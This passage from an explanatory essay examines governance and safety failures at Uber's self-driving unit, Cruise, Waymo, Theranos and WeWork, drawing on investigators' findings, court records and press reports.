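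The evidence against the operator was strong. Her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted this. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to stop the car. Arizona prosecutors later charged her.

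But Uber had given the operator a job that people do badly. The more reliably a machine works, the less people watch it, which researchers call automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. Google had seen the problem in 2013, when it let employees try cars that could drive themselves on motorways. Reuters reported in October 2017, five months before the crash, that cameras had filmed these employees using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. Uber could therefore have known that a rule against phones would not be enough.

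The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, so the order of causes in its finding does not show who deserved more blame. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, criticised the operator, Herzberg, Uber and federal regulators in a separate statement, and called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

Safety culture means the shared habits, roles and priorities that determine how an organisation handles risk. The term became common after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, and the NTSB's definition resembles one that British nuclear-safety advisers proposed in 1993. The NTSB looked for four things: written policies that assign responsibility for safety, a method for spotting and reducing risks, continual checks that the protections work, and training that makes staff take them seriously. Together these form a safety management system, which US aviation regulators promote.

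The NTSB relies on conditions that an auditor could have found before the crash, which partly answers the objection that investigators can always find a poor safety culture after someone has died. For example, Uber's policy required drug tests before hiring, at random during employment, and after a crash. The operator never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no evidence that drugs had affected her, so the missing tests did not cause the crash, but they show that Uber was not enforcing its own safety rules.

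### Arizona's light oversight

Uber had come to Arizona partly to escape stricter rules. In December 2016 it began testing in San Francisco without the $150 permit that California required. It argued that the rule did not apply to it, much as it had argued about taxi law. California revoked the cars' registrations within days, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey publicly welcomed them.

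Arizona did not ask companies to apply before testing with an operator in the car, and it had collected no safety information from them. Governor Doug Ducey had created an oversight committee in 2015, but according to IEEE Spectrum it met only twice. One member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety".

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. Twenty months later, other companies could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had, and the NTSB urged the state to make them submit a safety plan for experts to review. Federal oversight was also limited. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, invited developers to publish assessments of their own safety but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 developers had published one, while 62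 held permits to test in California.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it limited its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 mph, with two employees in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

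The engineers removed the one-second delay and let the software brake to soften a collision it could not prevent. They quadrupled the limit on how fast braking force could build up. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber also created a safety department separate from the engineers, hired a specialist from aviation to run operational safety, and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

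The NTSB welcomed these changes but described them as only a beginning. Uber expected to need until 2024 to put a full safety management system in place. It did not finish, because it sold the division to Aurora, another self-driving developer, in December 2020.

### Deadlines and the race with Waymo

The NTSB documented what Uber did but said little about why. It recorded that using one operator let Uber run more cars, and it accepted engineering explanations for the braking delay and for Uber switching off Volvo's system. It did not mention venture funding or name deadlines or competition as causes.

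Those explanations come from the press, often from unnamed employees. In the week after the crash, the New York Times reported that Uber planned to carry passengers without an operator by the end of 2018, and that its cars were struggling to drive 13 miles in Arizona without a human stepping in. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, was averaging nearly 5,600 miles between interventions in California, though companies counted interventions differently, so the comparison is rough. The Times also said that Khosrowshahi had considered closing the division and was due to visit in April. In November 2018, Business Insider reported that managers had wanted a smooth ride for him, which gave engineers a reason to reduce sudden braking. This fits Uber's account of action suppression, but nobody has published proof that the planned visit caused the decision.

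Uber and Waymo were clearly competing to develop driverless cars. Kalanick said publicly in 2016 that Uber could not survive if another company got there well before it did. Five weeks before the crash, Uber settled Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit by giving Waymo shares worth about $245m. A company that expects to fail if it comes second has a strong reason to hurry, whoever its investors are. But Uber's investors were also counting on driverless cars to lower its costs, so it is hard to separate competitive pressure from investor pressure.

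### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Cruise, a San Francisco developer of driverless taxis, began as a venture-backed startup in 2013. General Motors bought it in 2016 and later brought in other investors, including SoftBank and Honda. By 2023 it was carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel and expanding into several cities at once.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

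Cruise emphasised the other driver's role in its public account and left out the dragging. The next day it showed regulators a video of the crash in online meetings, but a poor connection interrupted the playback, and its staff did not point out what had happened after the first impact. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

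Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the department. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, though it did not conclude that staff had intended to deceive them in the meetings. But in a criminal case in November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal that deferred prosecution. It had already agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5m and California's utilities regulator $112,500.

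Together these penalties came to about $2.1m, a trivial sum compared with the more than $10bn that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did much more damage. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. The crash was therefore not the only reason for the closure, but the suspension had set Cruise back more than a year when Waymo was already ahead. Uber had cooperated better with investigators after the Tempe crash, giving them the data that exposed its own mistakes.

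### Waymo's slower expansion

Waymo started as a Google project in 2009 and did not offer the public driverless rides until 2020, in Phoenix. It reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025.

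By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had about three crashes causing death or serious injury, 95% fewer than the 58 expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It puts the reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians at 93%. The company publishes its data so that others can check them, but acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists, because human drivers leave many crashes unreported.

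The IIHS made its own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was only 35% lower in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, though Austin had few crashes. *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. The researchers also counted 50 comparable crashes involving Cruise vehicles but could not calculate a rate, because only Waymo had disclosed its driverless mileage.

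Two independent sets of figures therefore agree, but Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over Waymo's entire distance.

Waymo has had safety defects too. In December 2025 it filed a recall over software that could let its cars pass stopped school buses, though it had already updated the affected vehicles in November. A year later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had worked, in a review of 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to the agency's filing, as described in Bot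 Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency has not yet reached a conclusion. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

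Having a rich parent company may have helped Waymo to be patient, but it does not guarantee patience. Google and its parent, Alphabet, paid for the project alone until 2020, when Waymo took money from outside investors, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Cruise also had a rich parent, General Motors, which told its shareholders in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50bn a year by 2030. A forecast like that can create as much pressure to hurry as any venture fund.

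## Theranos and the investors and directors who did not check its claims

Theranos, a Californian company, claimed it could run hundreds of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, at 19, after leaving Stanford University, and by 2014 investors valued it at about $9bn. Unlike Uber, which hid information from officials but gave customers an app that worked as they expected, Theranos had a blood analyser that never did what the company claimed. Patients made medical decisions based on the test results.

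Much of the detail comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares in the United States. In a civil complaint, the SEC (2018) accused Holmes and Theranos of misleading investors, and both settled without admitting or denying the accusations. Much of the same evidence came up at criminal trials, where juries convicted Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, of defrauding investors. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld those convictions, and its *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025) summarises what the witnesses said.

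### What the analyser could do

Theranos built two main versions of its analyser. The older one, often called the Edison, could process only one sample at a time and run only immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect a substance in the blood. Theranos wanted the newer one, the miniLab, to combine several testing methods so that a desktop machine could replace a laboratory. In 2010 Holmes told Walgreens, a national pharmacy chain, that the miniLab could perform about 90% of the tests a large laboratory offered. Theranos promised to start testing in Walgreens stores by the end of that year.

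The service opened in September 2013 without the miniLab, which Theranos never used on a patient's sample in its clinical laboratory. Two months before the launch, Holmes and Balwani had asked engineers to modify other manufacturers' machines to accept finger-prick blood.

Theranos advertised more than 200 tests but ran at most 12 of them on the Edison and another 50 to 60 on the modified machines. It ran the remaining hundred or more on ordinary laboratory equipment or sent the samples elsewhere. In a separate complaint against Balwani, the SEC (2018) alleged that he had told laboratory staff to refer to the outside machines by code names, which hid them even from other employees.

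### Why diluted blood gives worse results

A finger prick yields only a few drops of blood. The commercial machines Theranos used needed more liquid than that, so the company diluted the samples. John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed Theranos in October 2015, describes the method in his 2018 book *Bad Blood*.

The laboratory has to multiply a diluted sample's reading to recover the original concentration, and this multiplies some of the machine's error too. Suppose a patient's potassium level is 4.8 units, just inside a normal range of about 3.5 to 5. Diluted to a quarter of its strength, the sample contains 1.2. If the machine reads 0.1 too high, it shows 1.3, and the laboratory multiplies by four and reports 5.2, which is abnormal. The same error on undiluted blood would have produced 4.9, which is still normal.

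An error that stays at, say, 2% of the reading does not grow in this way. But machines also have some fixed error, which matters more when there is less of the substance to measure. Dilution can push a sample below the range in which the manufacturer has shown the machine to be accurate, and each extra step of measuring and mixing adds a little more error.

Adam Rosendorff, a former laboratory director at Theranos, testified that red blood cells also burst more often when blood is collected by finger prick, spilling their contents into the sample and interfering with many tests. Potassium tests are one example, because red cells contain a lot of potassium. *A review of microsampling techniques and their social impact* concluded that running more than 200 tests on less than a tenth of a millilitre of blood was unrealistic even by 2018 standards.

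Before testing patients, laboratories check that a machine gives the right answer on a sample whose contents they know. Former employees, including Erika Cheung, testified that Theranos's Edison machine often failed this check. *Startup Ethics*, an article on the scientists and engineers at Theranos, reports that staff deleted data points from quality checks before results went out. Laboratories must also pass proficiency tests, in which they analyse samples for an outside body. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran these tests on other makers' machines while using its own for patients. When staff ran the same tests on both, the results differed greatly.

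### How Theranos raised more than $700m

In November 2013, two months after the launch, Balwani told Holmes that the company had $15m in cash. It was spending up to $2m a week, so it had less than two months left. From then until 2015, Theranos raised more than $700m in two rounds.

Prospective investors usually met Holmes at the company's headquarters and then saw a demonstration in which a technician pricked their fingers and an Edison or a miniLab appeared to process the blood. According to trial testimony summarised by the Ninth Circuit, the machine sometimes ran a program that tested nothing, while staff took the sample away and ran it on another manufacturer's analyser. Some investors tried the service at a Walgreens store instead. The SEC alleged that Holmes had staff remove tests from these investors' orders if Theranos could not do them with a finger prick.

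Holmes also told investors that the US military had used the technology on the battlefield in Afghanistan and aboard medical helicopters. One investor testified that he had heard of $200m in revenue from the Defense Department. The military had used Theranos's technology in a burn study, and three contracts had brought in about $300,000 in total. James Mattis, a retired general who joined the Theranos board in 2013, testified that the military had never put the Edison into the field, which investors could have learned by asking him.

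The financial forecasts were just as inaccurate. According to the SEC, in October 2014, with less than three months of the year left, Theranos gave some investors forecasts for that year that included the following figures.

| Revenue in 2014 | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Services to drug companies | $40m | None |
| Tests for hospitals | $46m | None |
| Tests for doctors' offices | $9m | None |
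| Total, including pharmacies | Over $100m | Little more than $100,000 |

Theranos also forecast about $1bn of revenue for 2015. Startups often miss their forecasts without committing fraud, but in August 2015 Holmes gave another investor a statement showing $108m of revenue for 2014, a year that had already ended. The company had sent the real figure to an outside firm valuing its shares, so it had correct accounts and chose not to show them to investors.

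### A board that could not overrule Holmes

By 2014 the directors included Mattis, two former secretaries of state (George Shultz and Henry Kissinger), a former defence secretary, two former senators, a retired admiral and a former head of the bank Wells Fargo. Two directors had medical training: William Foege, who had run the Centers for Disease Control, and Bill Frist, a heart surgeon before he entered the Senate. None had spent a career running a diagnostic laboratory. The directors were better able to help the company gain access to officials in Washington than to judge whether its blood tests worked.

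Carreyrou writes that in 2008 two executives warned an earlier board that Holmes's revenue forecasts had no basis. The directors decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it in a meeting of about two hours.

After early 2014, the other shareholders in Theranos could not have removed Elizabeth Holmes without her consent. She persuaded the board and shareholders to create a class of shares for her alone, with 100 votes each. Shareholders had a few days to consider the change. She then held just over half of the shares and more than 99% of the votes. At Uber, by comparison, the five firms that pushed out Travis Kalanick held about 40% of the votes. Shultz later testified that the Theranos board never took votes, since Holmes would do as she chose anyway.

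Holmes's control of the votes explains why the board couldn't remove her, but it is a weaker explanation for why so few directors asked for proof that the tests were accurate. Even without the votes to overrule her, directors could ask questions or resign in public.

### Why the checks failed

Due diligence means checking a company's claims before investing in it. Many investors in Theranos relied on the judgement of others who had not tested the device either.

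Theranos sent investors a binder that included press profiles, plans for the Walgreens stores and reports on its work with drug companies. These documents all seemed to provide independent support, but journalists had based the profiles largely on interviews with Holmes. For example, Fortune falsely reported in June 2014 that Theranos bought no analysers from other companies. Holmes then gave the article to investors.

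The drug company reports were more deceptive. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had put the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough on reports that praised the technology, and she had described the reports to Walgreens as independent validation. Representatives of the companies testified that they had not validated the technology or approved the use of their logos. Pfizer had looked into Theranos in 2008 and was unimpressed. Its representative found the answers to his technical questions "oblique, deflective, or evasive".

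Several endorsements are stronger evidence when the endorsers check the claims separately. Suppose Walgreens, a drug company and a magazine each have a one-in-five chance of endorsing a device that doesn't work. If they check it separately, the chance that all three endorse it is 1 in 125 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three rely on what Holmes tells them, the chance stays at one in five, and adding more endorsers who rely on her doesn't lower it.

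Investors also limited their checks because they were afraid of losing the deal. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100m investment for the family of Betsy DeVos, testified that they had been careful not to upset Holmes by checking too much, in case she withdrew the invitation to invest. Holmes could make secrecy look normal because many startups keep their methods from competitors, but a company can protect its designs and still let an outsider compare its results with those of an ordinary laboratory. In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, pointed out in a medical journal that Theranos had published almost nothing that other scientists could review.

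Walgreens had better access to Theranos than most investors, and in 2010 it hired Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant, to assess the company. According to Carreyrou, Theranos would not let Hunter see its laboratory and evaded his requests to compare its results with a hospital's. Hunter warned Walgreens that something was wrong. Walgreens went ahead with the deal and left Hunter out of its meetings after Theranos objected to him. One executive explained that Walgreens could not risk its rival CVS signing with Theranos six months later and the device turning out to be real.

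The executive's reasoning is understandable. If the device had worked, a rival's exclusive deal might have cost Walgreens far more than the $140m it eventually put into Theranos. But Walgreens could have guarded against that by buying an option on the technology, without offering the tests to patients before anyone had checked them. It took the legal risk more seriously than the question of accuracy. In 2011 it warned that the miniLab might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the two companies agreed to send samples to Theranos's central laboratories until Theranos had the necessary approvals.

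The supermarket chain Safeway also signed up in 2010 and spent heavily on clinics in its stores. According to the SEC, Safeway and Theranos had stopped talking by August 2014. Late that year, Holmes still told investors that the tests would reach more than 100 Safeway stores in January. Walgreens was also cutting back its plans, partly because so many customers were having blood drawn from a vein.

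### The investors who said no

Some specialist investors turned Theranos down. Early on, Holmes approached MedVenture Associates, a venture firm that invested in medical technology. Carreyrou reports that she could not answer the partners' detailed questions and walked out.

GV, Google's venture capital firm, also considered investing and did a very simple check. Bill Maris, its head at the time, said in 2015 that GV had sent a member of its life-science team to Walgreens for a test. The staff there wanted more blood than a finger prick would provide, and GV did not invest.

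*Sorry you asked?*, a history of patent battles over medical tests, adds that large drug and biotechnology companies mostly declined too. Venture firms reject nearly every company they meet, often for ordinary reasons, so a refusal does not necessarily mean that somebody had spotted a fraud. Expertise did not always protect investors. PFM, a San Francisco hedge fund with a team devoted to health care, invested about $96m in Theranos. Its partner Brian Grossman was the investor who testified about the supposed $200m from the military. He had asked about Theranos's revenue but accepted the company's own answers.

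### Tests that regulators did not review first

American regulators had two ways of overseeing blood tests. A company that sells test kits to laboratories generally needs the FDA to review them first. The FDA had long chosen not to require approval for laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory develops for use in its own facility. Instead, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees laboratories, inspects the laboratory, usually every two years, and concentrates on its staff, records and quality checks.

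Theranos said that its tests were exempt from outside review of whether they worked, because it tested samples in its own laboratories and did not sell its analyser. This let it offer the tests to the public without that review. The exemption made more sense for a hospital laboratory adapting a test for a rare disease than for a company planning to serve a national pharmacy chain.

According to the SEC, FDA officials told Holmes in late 2013 and throughout 2014 that Theranos's tests were not laboratory-developed tests and that the company needed FDA clearance or approval. Holmes agreed to apply, but told investors she was doing so voluntarily. The FDA cleared one Theranos test, for herpes, in July 2015, after customers had been buying the others for nearly two years.

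This gap is still open. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to regulate laboratory-developed tests as devices, but a federal court struck it down in 2025 and the FDA then withdrew it, according to *LDTs in Flux* (2026). The experts in that article defend these tests as essential and think stronger laboratory rules would protect patients better than FDA review. The Theranos case partly supports their view because a laboratory inspection eventually exposed the problems, but it also shows that such inspections can come very late.

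### What the inspectors found

CMS inspected the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, in autumn 2015, after Cheung complained. In January 2016 it told the company that failures in haematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The Washington Post's *CMS* (2016) reported that the agency uses this term when a laboratory's failings have caused, or are likely to cause, serious injury or death. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* notes that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had any deficiency in haematology.

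According to Dark Daily (2016), a news service for laboratory managers, one of the tests in question measured how quickly blood clots. Doctors use it to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding, and too little can allow a stroke. The Edison could not run this test, so the danger would have remained even if the device had worked perfectly.

Theranos answered in February that it had corrected the faults. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company in March, rejected that answer almost point by point. Theranos had said several times that it expected no effect on patients, without showing why. It had identified clotting-test results that needed correcting, but took nearly seven weeks after fixing the fault to start sending the corrected reports. One quality log recorded that staff had finished checking a laboratory supply four days before it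 arrived.

The letter also questioned whether the Edison gave consistent results when it measured the same sample repeatedly. At the time of the inspection, Theranos's rules generally allowed a spread of up to 15% of the average. Its reply to CMS contained a new rule that allowed 20%, along with data showing spreads of 18.7% to 63.8%, most of which exceeded even the new limit.

Kingshuk Das, the laboratory director Holmes hired to respond to CMS, reviewed the quality data for 2014 and 2015. His team concluded that every Edison result might have affected a patient. Das testified that he told Holmes the machines seemed never to have worked properly, and that she blamed how the laboratory had run them. Theranos voided all Edison results from those two years.

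### Harm to patients

Brennan (2017) reported in *Theranos Agrees to Two Year Ban, Refunds Every Arizonan* that Theranos eventually voided or corrected more than 830,000 results, about 11% of the total. Carreyrou puts the number for California and Arizona at nearly one million. Voiding a result means that the laboratory no longer vouches for its accuracy, so some voided results may have been right by luck, but patients had no way of knowing which.

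Several people received false alarms from Theranos tests. Dark Daily (2018) describes Sheri Ackert, a breast-cancer survivor whose results suggested that her cancer had returned or that she had a rare tumour. A retest at another laboratory contradicted those results. KQED reports that a patient in the Phoenix area went to the emergency room unnecessarily because of a wrong result. At the criminal trials, one woman testified that Theranos had told her she was HIV-positive when she was not. Another said that its results had wrongly suggested she was losing her pregnancy.

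These cases probably underrepresent patients who were falsely reassured. A false alarm usually leads to a second test that exposes the mistake, but a reassuring result gives the patient no reason to check. If an illness gets worse months later, nobody might think to connect it with the blood test.

A Theranos spokeswoman said the company believed there had been "no harm to patients" but had not studied the question comprehensively, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In latest stumble, Theranos retracts blood tests* (2016). She told CBS News that the Arizona laboratory, which did more than 90% of the testing, had passed its own inspection. That is a fair point about the scale of the danger, but it does not defend the Edison, because Theranos did most of its testing on other makers' machines. *We Just Learned a Lot More About How Badly Theranos Labs* (Mukherjee, 2017) reported that the company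 also failed to make sure that all the affected patients heard about the errors.

In April 2017 Theranos agreed to refund everyone in Arizona who had bought its tests, a total of $4.65m, while denying that it had broken the state's consumer law. *AG Brnovich Obtains $4.65 Million for Arizonans Who Purchased Theranos Blood Tests*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, reports that about 1.5 million tests were sold to more than 175,000 people, so the refunds came to roughly $3 a test. They covered what customers had paid, but not the cost of retesting, unnecessary treatment or distress.

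### Was this a failure of venture capital?

Many venture capitalists say that Theranos has little to do with them. Most of its money came from rich families and individuals. The Walton family, heirs to the Walmart fortune, invested about $150m, the media owner Rupert Murdoch about $120m, and the DeVos and Cox families $100m each. Together they supplied nearly two-thirds of what Theranos raised from late 2013 onwards. In the University of Richmond's law review, Ashburn counts $686m as venture funding, but that total makes sense only if the term includes money from anyone who buys shares in a startup.

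Most of the late investors in Theranos, unlike venture funds, had no deadline for returning money to anyone, and many were investing their own fortunes. They had less reason to demand a quick exit. Little suggests that they pushed Holmes to launch early or lie, and if anything, they asked too little of her. So Theranos is weak evidence for Broughman and Wansley's theory that venture investors push cautious founders into taking risks.

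Venture capitalists were involved in Theranos from the beginning. Tim Draper of Draper Fisher Jurvetson was among the first to invest, and the veteran investor Donald Lucas chaired the board when it decided to remove Holmes in 2008 and then changed its mind. The later investors also accepted terms that venture-backed startups had made familiar: a founder with extra votes, a secret technology, and a price based on what the company might become. Without those precedents, asking investors for $100m while offering them hardly any votes and no independent test results would have looked much stranger.

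The startup customs of secrecy and founder control help explain why Holmes and Balwani's deception lasted so long, but they cannot explain why the two deceived people, because other startups have followed the same customs without faking demonstrations. In the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), Jina Choi, who ran the agency's San Francisco office, said that innovators owe investors an honest account of how well a product works now, as well as their hopes for its future.

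The late investors eventually gained some power. In 2017 Theranos agreed not to issue new shares or change its bylaws unless a majority of those who had invested since 2013 approved. By the end of that year the company was close to bankruptcy, and it dissolved in September 2018.

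## WeWork and the limits of investor control

Investors in WeWork, unlike those in Theranos, knew from the company's losses that it was a long way from its promises. Adam Neumann and Miguel McKelvey founded it in New York in 2010 to rent out shared offices. In January 2019 its largest backer, SoftBank, valued it at $47bn. By October it had failed to list on the stock market and needed a rescue that valued it at about $8bn.

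WeWork is mostly a case of failed governance and lost money. The company did little physical harm, and its one well-known safety problem was minor compared with those at Uber or Theranos. But it is one of the clearest examples of what can happen once outsiders can read a startup's accounts.

### Long leases and short memberships

WeWork leased office space for 10 to 15 years at a time, according to the research company Sacra. It renovated the space and let desks and rooms to members, many of whom could leave at a month's notice. Suppose a building costs $12m a year in rent and running costs and brings in $15m when full. WeWork makes $3m a year at full occupancy and breaks even at 80%. If a recession leaves the building 60% full, income falls to $9m and WeWork loses $3m a year for as long as the lease lasts.

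By mid-2019 WeWork had committed to about $47bn of future rent, while its customers had committed to pay it only $4bn. The parent company's risk was smaller than these figures suggest, because it usually signed leases through subsidiaries and guaranteed only part of the rent.

Investors covered the losses, which grew about as fast as revenue until the end of 2018. The figures below come from WeWork's August 2019 share prospectus, which the Los Angeles Times (2019) and the financial news site AlphaStreet covered. Some reports gave smaller losses because they left out the part that fell on outside shareholders in WeWork's subsidiaries.

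| Period | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $436m | $430m |
| 2017 | $886m | $933m |
| 2018 | $1.82bn | $1.93bn |
| First half of 2019 | $1.54bn | $905m |

WeWork's operating loss doubled from $678m in the first half of 2018 to $1.37bn in the first half of 2019. A large accounting gain unrelated to renting offices made the 2019 period look like an improvement, because it reduced the net loss but isn't counted in the operating loss.

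WeWork defended its losses by saying that most of its offices were new. About 70% had been open for two years or less, and the company said it could become profitable if it stopped expanding. This was plausible, since the rent on a new office is the same whether or not it has filled up. But nobody could test the claim while WeWork kept opening offices, and the company steered investors towards more favourable figures. For a bond sale in 2018 it devised "community adjusted EBITDA", a measure of profit that left out head-office, marketing and expansion costs. By this measure, the 2017 loss of $933m became a profit of $233m.

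### SoftBank and the $47bn valuation

Neumann now says that WeWork nearly chose to grow more slowly. Arshad (2026), in *Adam Neumann says a half-hour car ride with Masayoshi Son*, reports Neumann's account of meeting Son, SoftBank's founder, in late 2016. The night before, WeWork's board had agreed that Neumann would raise $300m to $400m, slow the company's growth, make a profit and go public. Son spent 12 minutes in WeWork's lobby and then invited Neumann into his car. By the end of the ride, Son had offered more than $4bn and they had signed the terms on an iPad. SoftBank announced the $4.4bn investment the following year.

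Neumann told this story ten years later and has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but there is other evidence that Son pushed for speed. *Fraud in startups* (Gleason, Kannan and Rauch, 2022) quotes Son telling Neumann, "I need you to go crazier, faster, bigger and more". If Neumann's account is right, WeWork's earlier investors had settled on a cautious plan, and one new investor with enough cash reversed it. SoftBank also bought some of the existing shareholders' shares, which gave them a reason to go along.

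SoftBank set the $47bn valuation when it invested another $2bn in January 2019. It had considered spending about $16bn to buy most of the company, but the Saudi and Abu Dhabi state funds that had backed its Vision Fund reportedly objected.

A startup's headline valuation is its latest share price multiplied by its total number of shares, even though the newest shares usually come with better terms than the older ones. Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, whose research Gleason and colleagues cite, estimated that startups valued above $1bn are overvalued by 48% on average. WeWork's share price was weaker evidence of the company's value than most, because it was set by a single buyer, SoftBank, which already owned a large stake and would have had to admit a loss on it if the price had been lower.

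### Neumann's votes and his dealings with WeWork

Most of Neumann's shares carried 20 votes each. He owned more than 113 million of these shares, according to Calcalist's *WeWork’s Prospectus*, so he had nearly 2.3 billion votes. If all other shares carry one vote, someone with 20-vote shares can outvote everybody else while owning just under 5% of a company. The We Company, as WeWork's parent was then called, warned investors in its prospectus that Neumann's control would "significantly limit your ability to influence corporate matters".

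Under the arrangements, if Adam Neumann died, his wife, Rebekah Neumann, would help choose the next chief executive, and his shares would keep their extra votes if they passed to certain relatives or other permitted heirs. In Lincoln Daily News' *Founder's grip on WeWork may be hard for investors to stomach*, Charles Elson, a corporate governance specialist at the University of Delaware, said someone independent should run the succession, but added that it hardly mattered because the family would keep control either way.

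Neumann also did business with the company he controlled. He part-owned buildings that WeWork leased, and he borrowed money from WeWork. A company controlled by the founders received $5.9m in WeWork shares for the rights to the word "We". Before the planned listing, Neumann had raised about $700m by selling some of his shares and borrowing against others. Unlike the cautious founders in Broughman and Wansley's account, Neumann needed little encouragement to take risks, but the money meant he could stay rich if WeWork failed.

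A company can legally do business with its founder if it follows the rules on approval and disclosure. Gleason and colleagues describe WeWork as a case of fraud, but no court has found that it was. The SEC investigated the company after the listing failed and has announced no charges.

### Seven weeks from filing to withdrawal

WeWork sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus in December 2018 and published the prospectus on 14 August 2019. The company badly needed the share sale to succeed because banks had agreed to lend it up to $6bn only if it raised at least $3bn from new shareholders.

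Much of the bad news was already public. The bond documents had revealed the losses in 2018, and the Wall Street Journal had reported in January 2019 that Neumann was leasing buildings to WeWork. But the prospectus brought everything together, with audited accounts, for fund managers who had no earlier investment in WeWork to defend, and they would not buy shares at anything close to a $47bn valuation.

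Neumann tried to save the sale with concessions. He returned the $5.9m, and on 13 September the company cut his votes from 20 per share to ten and barred his family from the board (Turner and Tan, 2019, *WeWork Cuts Power of Founder Adam Neumann*). The cut changed little, because a founder with ten votes per share still needs only about 9% of the shares to control a company. Within days WeWork postponed the listing. On 24 September Neumann resigned as chief executive and accepted three votes per share, and at the end of the month WeWork withdrew the offering.

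Neumann's investors included Benchmark, the venture firm that had led the revolt against Travis Kalanick at Uber. The investors could not vote Neumann out because he had enough votes to replace the board. But WeWork was only weeks from running out of cash, and they had the money to save it. SoftBank's billions had earlier freed Neumann from this kind of pressure. In October SoftBank rescued the company and agreed to buy much of Neumann's stake. He has since raised money for a new housing business.

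Other people fared much worse. WeWork laid off about 2,400 employees that November. Mutual funds run by Fidelity, Vanguard and T. Rowe Price had also bought WeWork shares, so ordinary savers were exposed to a private company that most of them had never chosen to invest in.

### Bankruptcy and recovery

WeWork did list in October 2021, by merging with BowX, a listed shell company set up to buy a business. The deal valued it at about $9bn. By then the pandemic had emptied offices while the rent was still due, which is the risk of taking long leases and selling short memberships. In 2022 it lost $2.3bn on revenue of $3.25bn, according to The Real Deal's *WeWork halves annual loss to $2.3 billion* (2023). It filed for bankruptcy in November 2023 with nearly $19bn of debt. Shareholders had been able to read its accounts every quarter and sell whenever they liked, but this did not reduce the cost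 of its leases.

In bankruptcy, WeWork got out of more than 100 leases and shed over $4bn of debt, according to the property site CREtech. Yardi Systems, which makes property software, took a majority stake as part of a $450m investment (Commercial Observer, *Anant Yardi and John Santora*, 2026). WeWork is now private again. It made a profit in 2025 on revenue of nearly $2.3bn (Mullich, *WeWork*, 2026). It has 550,000 members and more than 600 locations, many of them franchised (Brady, *WeWork’s latest comeback bet fits inside a phone booth*, 2026). WeWork was partly right that it could make money once it stopped racing to expand, but it first needed a bankruptcy court to release it from many of its leases.

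### The phone booths

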